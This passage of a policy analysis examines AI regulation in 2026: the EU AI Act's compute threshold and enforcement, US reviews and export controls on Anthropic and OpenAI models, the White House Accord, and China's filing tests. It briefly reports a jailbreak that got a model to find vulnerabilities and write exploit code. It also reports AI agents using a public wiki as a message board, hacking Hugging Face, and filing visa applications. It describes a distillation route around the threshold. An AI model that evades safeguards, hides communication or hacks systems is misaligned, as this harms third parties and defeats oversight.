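2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is below, the developer keeps monitoring the total.
3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the category.
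4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and gives reasons.

The developer has to prove its case, for instance with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the frontier. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission sees safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties rather than a reason to be exempt from them. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

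Objections should become more attractive as the largest training runs grow. A company that trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could point out that the largest known run was about 25 times as big. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model is above the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer.

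These duties apply only if the model is on the EU market. Offering it through an app, a download or paid access over the internet counts, as does internal use that is essential for providing a service to others. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's legal provider.

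### Which compute counts

The guidelines give a fairly detailed answer to what "training compute" includes:

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
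| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models | No |
| Safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research | No |

In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the compute for every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning should count, including failed ones. California's statute leaves that question open.

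The exclusion for distillation creates a possible loophole. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and keeps it in-house. The large model writes 1 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 50 billion parameters, which the developer trains on 20 trillion tokens in total:

training the small model: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

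writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the small model is below the threshold even though it learned from a model far above it. If the developer released only the small model, the act would not presume that it posed a systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that every such definition rewards designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. (Lennart Heim worked on both this study and the 2024 paper of the same title.)

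Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer with an honest estimate just under 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't have to notify anyone, although the true figure could be almost 1.3 × 10^25. This margin of error covers part of the range in which the notch model predicts that developers would cut their runs, so small cuts might not be visible even in the Commission's data.

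### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

One third of the compute originally used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could train the model further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below that threshold, although a new model trained from scratch with the same compute would be presumed to fall in the systemic-risk category. A company can therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP without taking on the duties by building on a large open-weight model. However, the one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still object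 if the modified model were much more capable or dangerous.

If a company modifying a systemic-risk model doesn't know the model's original training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for the modification drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, this is a thirtieth of the normal threshold. A developer of open-weight models can spare its users this lower threshold by publishing its training compute, which gives it a modest commercial reason to disclose a number that most developers keep secret.

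### Notifications and designations so far

The Commission expected developers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. The names of those that did so do not seem to be public. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

There are no well-known cases of a developer contesting the presumption, or of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. Such cases may have gone unreported, because much of the information developers give the Commission is confidential.

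The Commission may well have designated no models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that gave low priority to the criteria for designation. Lexis+ noted that it was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt them that year. The scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model, had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in late July 2026. The power to add smaller models makes the EU's law look better designed than California's, but so far it seems to have made little difference in practice.

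### Extra time for older models

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. These should include nearly all of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so the Act's requirements do not yet fully apply to most of the models that researchers would use to study its threshold.

Developers could therefore gain two more years to comply by releasing a model slightly early. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the deadline, and could probably have released it a week earlier if it had cared much about the extra time. This is only one release, and OpenAI may have planned to comply anyway, but it is some evidence that the deadline did not have a large effect on release dates.

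The rules may also favour updates over new models. The European Commission treats anything a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as the same model. A company that keeps improving an old base model through reinforcement learning might therefore keep the 2027 deadline, while a company that pretrains a new one would have to comply at once. Developers also have technical reasons to reuse base models, so researchers would struggle to show that this rule influenced them.

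Later legislation does not seem to have changed the dates or the threshold for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions no similar delay for general-purpose models.

### The first formal requests

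The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests that day.

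According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of all general-purpose models have to publish these summaries, so the second set is better evidence about the law's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP than about the systemic-risk category.

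Still, the number suggests that being covered by a definition was not enough to make many companies publish a summary. Some may have had only older models, for which they had until 2027 to comply, so some of the missing summaries may not have been violations. If most of the companies published one soon after the request arrived, having not done so for a year, that would be good evidence that enforcement changed their behaviour and that coverage alone had not.

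It is less clear who received the safety questions. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission published no list. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that officials were reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

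At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that officials could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. They would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission does not seem to have ordered any recalls or imposed any fines under these powers by early December.

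### Incident reports and access to models

OpenAI has reported at least one incident to the EU, in which its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report. A company has little reason to file a formal report unless the law requires one, so this is some of the better evidence that the AI Act changed what a developer did.

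OpenAI may have reported the episode late. The act requires reports "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and Cornelißen cites The Next Web's reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI reported only once the story was about to come out, the law had much less effect than the existence of a report suggests.

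The EU's definition of an incident is also easier to meet than California's. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure, without requiring proof of a higher risk of mass casualties. This plausibly covers the attack on Hugging Face, which California officials decided was not reportable. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about hacking incidents before the incidents became public. Enforcement had not yet begun, so any fine would have come later.

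The EU's rules may not reach a model that a developer never releases. Huxiu points out that the act excludes models used for research and development before they are on the market. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by extending the duties for a released model back to the start of pretraining. They don't clearly cover the more capable model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI used only internally. California's law covers internal use, but only for models above 10^26 FLOP.

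Officials also gained access to more models during 2026. In May, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given them access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission's power to demand access began between those dates, so it may have helped. But the summer's hacking incidents gave both companies other reasons to cooperate, and Mythos 5 was a newer model than the one discussed in May. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos without any comparable law.

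### The Code of Practice

Developers can acquire a status by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signing is voluntary and doesn't affect whether the law covers a developer.

Signing the Code affects how the Commission treats a developer. Officials concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce fines for those that do. The AI Office also promised to assume good faith in the first year if a signatory had not yet implemented everything. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A company that signs only some chapters gets the benefits only for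 those chapters.

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign at all, as PPC Land reported at the time. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which also assessed practices outside the Code, allows a rough comparison:

| Developer | Position on the Code | Named as publishing a fuller safety framework | Failing grade in the index |
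|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | No |

Meta, which did not sign, published a fuller framework and avoided a failing grade, while Mistral and xAI failed despite having signed the safety chapter. If signing made a big difference, we would expect Meta to have done worst. However, the comparison covers only six companies, which differ in many other ways. Meta also has the same legal duties as the others, so it may have done similar work without signing. The comparison therefore concerns the effect of signing and is little evidence of the effect of the AI Act itself.

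The Code visibly influenced OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which adopted harmful manipulation as a risk category. There is weaker evidence that the Code led Anthropic to limit Mythos to selected partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* observes that staged access is one of the measures recommended for systemic risks and that Anthropic signed the Code. But Anthropic restricted the model everywhere, including places where the Code doesn't apply, and said it wanted to prevent misuse.

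### Models delayed in or withheld from the EU

A developer that wants to avoid the EU's duties loses less by keeping a model out of the EU than by training a smaller one, because it can still offer the better model elsewhere. Delayed EU releases are therefore a natural place to look for an effect of the systemic-risk category.

Several companies have delayed AI products in the EU, but the best-known cases involved other laws:

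| Product | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, months after the US and UK | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from the EU in 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; Axios reported that the problem was data protection |
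| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in June 2024; it reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Competition rules in the Digital Markets Act |

In July 2024, Meta made Llama 3.1 405B available in the EU, although the model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold. A few months later, it withheld from the EU two models that could process images, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. If Meta had been worried about the compute threshold, it would have been more likely to withhold the larger model and release the smaller ones.

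All four delays began before the systemic-risk duties applied, so at most they could reflect fear of future rules. Since August 2025, no major developer seems to have publicly cited the systemic-risk category as a reason for withholding a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, so some unannounced delays may have gone unnoticed. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of action by the US government.

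Companies' public explanations are not fully reliable, since a company might blame a law to pressure legislators or to excuse a product that wasn't ready. These incentives would lead companies to blame the AI Act too often, so the lack of such complaints is mild evidence that the category has not kept many important models out of the EU.

### Advice to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. One option was to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25.

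The Commission has not adopted the main recommendation. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December.

Other parts of the advice resemble what the Commission did. Its guidelines count all compute that directly updates a model's parameters and then list exceptions, as the study suggested. The experts advising the Joint Research Centre also contributed to the guidelines, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. The study also recommended that developers estimate compute in two ways, from their hardware and from the model's size, so that officials could spot inconsistencies, but the Commission lets developers choose one method.

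Anthropic's proposal for California goes in the opposite direction, because the company was more concerned about capable models that a high threshold would exclude. Erben and colleagues wanted the rules to cover a manageable number of models, and expected dangerous models below the threshold to be covered by designation.

The case for raising the EU's threshold looks weaker after Anthropic's December disclosure than it did in 2025. Some of the company's frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so at the higher threshold the Commission would have had to designate them individually, through a procedure it had given low priority.

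Raising the threshold would still have the advantage of giving developers near it less reason to train a smaller model, as the notch model predicts.

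## What happens when release depends on official permission

California, New York, Illinois and the EU impose duties on developers of capable models, but a developer that fulfils them can release a model when it likes. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch. It did both before deciding which models its own new category covered.

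| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to both; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
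| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | News breaks that the government has finished its review framework |
| September | OpenAI says it has submitted its Astra model for review |

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned two weeks after the export controls, but the dates in Anthropic's announcements are 19 days apart.

### An order without a definition

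The order grew out of worry about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose release the company limited in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order that month but called it off, saying he worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order only 30. Technology companies had wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

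The length of the review matters a lot in a field that moves this fast. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and a developer has to hold back every model for d days. At any given time, its newest product will have had less training compute than it would have had without the wait:

shortfall = 1 − 5^(−d/365)

The compute shortfall is 6% for a 14-day wait, 12% for 30 days and 33% for 90 days. A 30-day wait reduces compute by about half as much as the largest cut in the notch model's $5 million example, but it applies to every covered model. A developer that would have spent the 30 days on its own tests anyway has no shortfall.

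The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration had no choice, because a mandatory system would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The classified test for a "covered frontier model" was not due until 1 August, so a finished definition can't have caused either of the June interventions.

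### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

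The directive restricted one group of users, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls in this way.

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it because it was a legal order. The order was based on the legal category of access by foreign nationals, not on training compute or the company's revenue.

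The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but several of the models are public, so other researchers could check it.

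Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This is a real change in safety practice, and the government very probably caused it. A company that considered the problem minor would otherwise have had little reason to inconvenience its customers to fix it, at least within three weeks.

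The change probably didn't make the world much safer. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same thing, an attacker blocked by the new classifier can switch to one of them. Anthropic's accompanying promises could matter more. It offered the government expanded access to models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the shutdown only partly explains the offer.

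Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. In June the government had no agreed scale of this kind, and developers could not know what sort of flaw would lead the government to withdraw a model.

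Officials also decided who could have access while the controls were in force. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That sounds like a broader aim than fixing one jailbreak, though it may just have been loose wording.

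### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, which deal with cybersecurity and with science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch but was starting with a limited one at the government's request. The request delayed the public release by 13 days. Altman's statement is some of the best causal evidence on frontier AI policy so far, because outsiders rarely learn what a developer would otherwise have done.

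It's less clear why OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objects to this kind of process as a long-term default, but says it accepted the limits as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. That suggests it feared refusal would cause a longer delay, which was reasonable because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI also wanted to help design the review framework, which was another reason to cooperate. Informal pressure was the immediate cause, and the threat of export controls probably made it effective.

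Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI writes that it had shared their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved it. The difference matters because, if officials could remove companies from the list of partners rather than only receive it, they were controlling who could buy the product and not just observing a launch.

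The request mostly changed the release date. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own policy. It used the preview for further testing and to check whether the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Unlike in the Fable 5 episode, the government's request does not seem to have led to a new safeguard.

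### The secret framework

The administration had finished its framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only selected companies would know the details.

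In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one happened. So there is no public record of whether the director of the National Security Agency designated Astra as a covered frontier model, how long the review took, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra in August under its own safety policy, so even a visible delay could have come from either the pause or the review.

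This is the only publicly known case in which the order's own definition could have affected a developer. The only evidence is a friendly remark from a chief executive who will need to submit more models.

The secrecy could also affect testing in other countries. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the framework prevented this in future, it would exclude one group of experienced testers while adding another.

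The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from American developers, though the breadth of the exemption is unclear without the text. Few leading developers would find it worthwhile to publish a model's weights just to avoid the review. If a model earns most of its money over six months, a 30-day delay costs about a sixth of that revenue. Publishing the weights lets anyone else run the model, so the developer could easily lose more than a sixth of its sales. The exemption is worth more to companies that were going to publish the weights anyway, and it spares them a handicap against Chinese competitors.

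The exemption seems backwards for safety, because a check before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for the ones the government reviews. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often train the safeguards away.

### The case for review and the problem of planning

There is a good argument for reviewing models that are very good at hacking, because the same skills help attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to install fixes. If banks and hospitals can use a model to look for their own weaknesses a month before it becomes public, they can repair some of them before criminals get the same help. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, one of the sharper critiques of the secret framework, De Mooy (2026) starts by accepting that review is reasonable in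 principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades.

A capability test is also more directly relevant than a compute threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is a better foundation for regulation than the one in Biden's order. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

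De Mooy mainly objects that developers can't predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model, because the test is classified. This makes it hard to schedule a launch, promise customers a date or decide whether a less capable version would avoid the delay. The order also doesn't specify when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out.

The objection is weaker for large companies with good contacts in Washington. They can ask officials about a model still in development, and OpenAI and Anthropic presumably do so constantly. A small developer, or a hospital that depends on someone else's model, has less chance to find out what officials think. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, and the government has published no criteria for getting that access.

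Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the categories of capability that lead to a review. De Mooy gives the example of encryption, where export rules stated the key lengths that needed a licence while the government's own methods stayed classified. A published category would give developers a line to stay just below, though they can't adjust a model's hacking ability as finely as Nvidia adjusted a chip's connection speed. The benefit to honest companies seems larger than the risk that others will game the rules.

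De Mooy also wants developers to be allowed to release a model by default if the government has not finished by the end of the maximum period. Officials who want a longer delay would have to name the legal power they are using. This default would probably be more useful for planning than publishing the whole test, because a company that knows the worst case can build it into its schedule.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

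Commentators on both the left and the right call the system de facto licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare analysis, makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it, even though no single step created a licence. He also argues that the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to everyone else. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

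The events of June and July fit this description well. Officials told one developer to stop and asked another to wait, and both complied. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, a phrase people use when describing a permit.

There is much less evidence from the period since August. No refusals under the framework are publicly known, but officials may have refused models in private, and a lack of refusals is hard to interpret in any licensing system. No company is known to have released a strong model against the government's wishes. If one did so without consequences, the licensing argument would look much weaker.

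Officials could also use their control over release to obtain unrelated concessions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that when a company needs the government's permission to earn revenue, the government can start with reasonable safety conditions and move on to restricting speech. Conner worries about favouritism, since outsiders wouldn't know if officials delayed one company's model and approved a competitor's. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but secret reviews would make both hard to detect.

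In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The framework may have made the process more regular for the companies that know its contents.

### The label on Anthropic

The government has also tried to change a developer's behaviour by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), but did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March 2026.

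The department used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different results to the statutes' wording. One statute requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and on 27 August a court in California ruled that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not meet that requirement. The other covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of the motive. Anthropic has challenged that ruling too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

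The label clearly affected customers. The department began to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for it. The rest of the federal government can still buy them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic kept both restrictions, so the department did not get what it wanted from the developer. The effect on competitors may have been larger. Conner suggests that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it signed its own contract for classified work the next day, though OpenAI might have accepted the terms anyway.

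Under the appeals court's reading, any leading developer could be labelled a supply-chain risk if the other conditions were met, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic received the label because Claude would not do certain things. Three months later, the company had to withdraw Fable 5 because people could persuade the model to do too much. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government would struggle to tell from these two cases how strict its safeguards should be.

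The court cases also help explain why developers negotiate over release dates. A model will probably have a successor within six months, so a court victory after that long is of little use. Anthropic waited 177 days for the ruling in California and 206 days for the one in Washington, but it got Fable 5 back in 19 days by working with officials.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers companies because they signed it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which some reports list as its AI business xAI, signed on 29 September. They agreed to four layers of control:

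- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they access other systems in unintended ways, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move from the June order towards what the president called self-policing.

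The original text of the accord had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with officials, the companies committed to having an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the end of January, according to the summary of the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

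The accord covers a company only if it signs, however dangerous its models are, so the accord covers a different set of companies than a compute threshold would. Nvidia signed, although its largest model on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 was trained with less than a fifth of the compute in California's threshold. Microsoft did not sign, although the Commerce Department had considered its models important enough to test in May.

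The accord's effect, if any, will soon be visible. If several signatories announce their first safety auditor in the last weeks of December, the accord will be the most likely reason, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Such announcements would be weak evidence of safer models, because a company could meet the deadline with an auditor who starts on 31 December under a narrow contract. Companies that already had outside evaluators might just start calling them auditors.

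The signatories have another reason to cooperate. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the accord's deadlines. Companies that meet those deadlines will be better able to argue that legislation is unnecessary.

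Clayton also described direct government pressure on Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said the government immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He did not mention a legal definition. Anthropic had good reason to agree, because it was in a dispute with one department and depended on another for its releases.

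### China's filing system

China has made public release depend on an official procedure since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service and can reject it, so in practice the filing works as a licence.

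The rules have no compute threshold. The provider of a small public chatbot has to file, while a company that trains a huge model for research or internal use does not. The rules also don't cover services offered only abroad.

The pass marks are public. A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, tells providers to build three banks of test questions:

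| Question bank | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce unsafe content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable in a manual sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |

A model that refused every question would get full marks on the second test but fail the third, which includes harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history. Providers therefore have to teach the model, or a filter around it, to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions on average would still reach 95% by chance in about one in ten samples of 300 questions.

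The standard lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The tests don't measure whether a model can hack into a bank or escape its developer's control.

Many companies have gone through the procedure. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total should be much higher now. The regulator doesn't publish how many applications were refused or withdrawn, so we can't calculate a pass rate.

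Official approval almost certainly set the release date for four companies' chatbots. Baidu had shown Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened theirs on the same day, and four competitors are unlikely to have chosen the same date by chance.

There is also evidence that developers changed their products. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with questions. An employee at one AI company said the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed months later on its second attempt. Companies removed problematic material from their training data and added filters that replaced sensitive answers as the model produced them.

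The best comparison comes from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which Wired tested in January 2025 both in the company's own app and on other computers. Some of the censorship happened only in the app, while some was built into the model through training. The app-only censorship is hard to explain except by Chinese rules. But China had strict laws on online content long before 2023, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of Chinese content control in general than of the effect of the filing requirement.

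### Comparing the two systems

| | United States, June to December 2026 | China, since August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Delays of 13 and 19 days in the two known cases | Months for at least one company |
| Visible effects | Two models withdrawn, one launch restricted | Chatbots opened on approval; filters on political subjects |
| Predictability | Secret test, though developers can ask officials | Public pass marks, but unclear reasons for failure |
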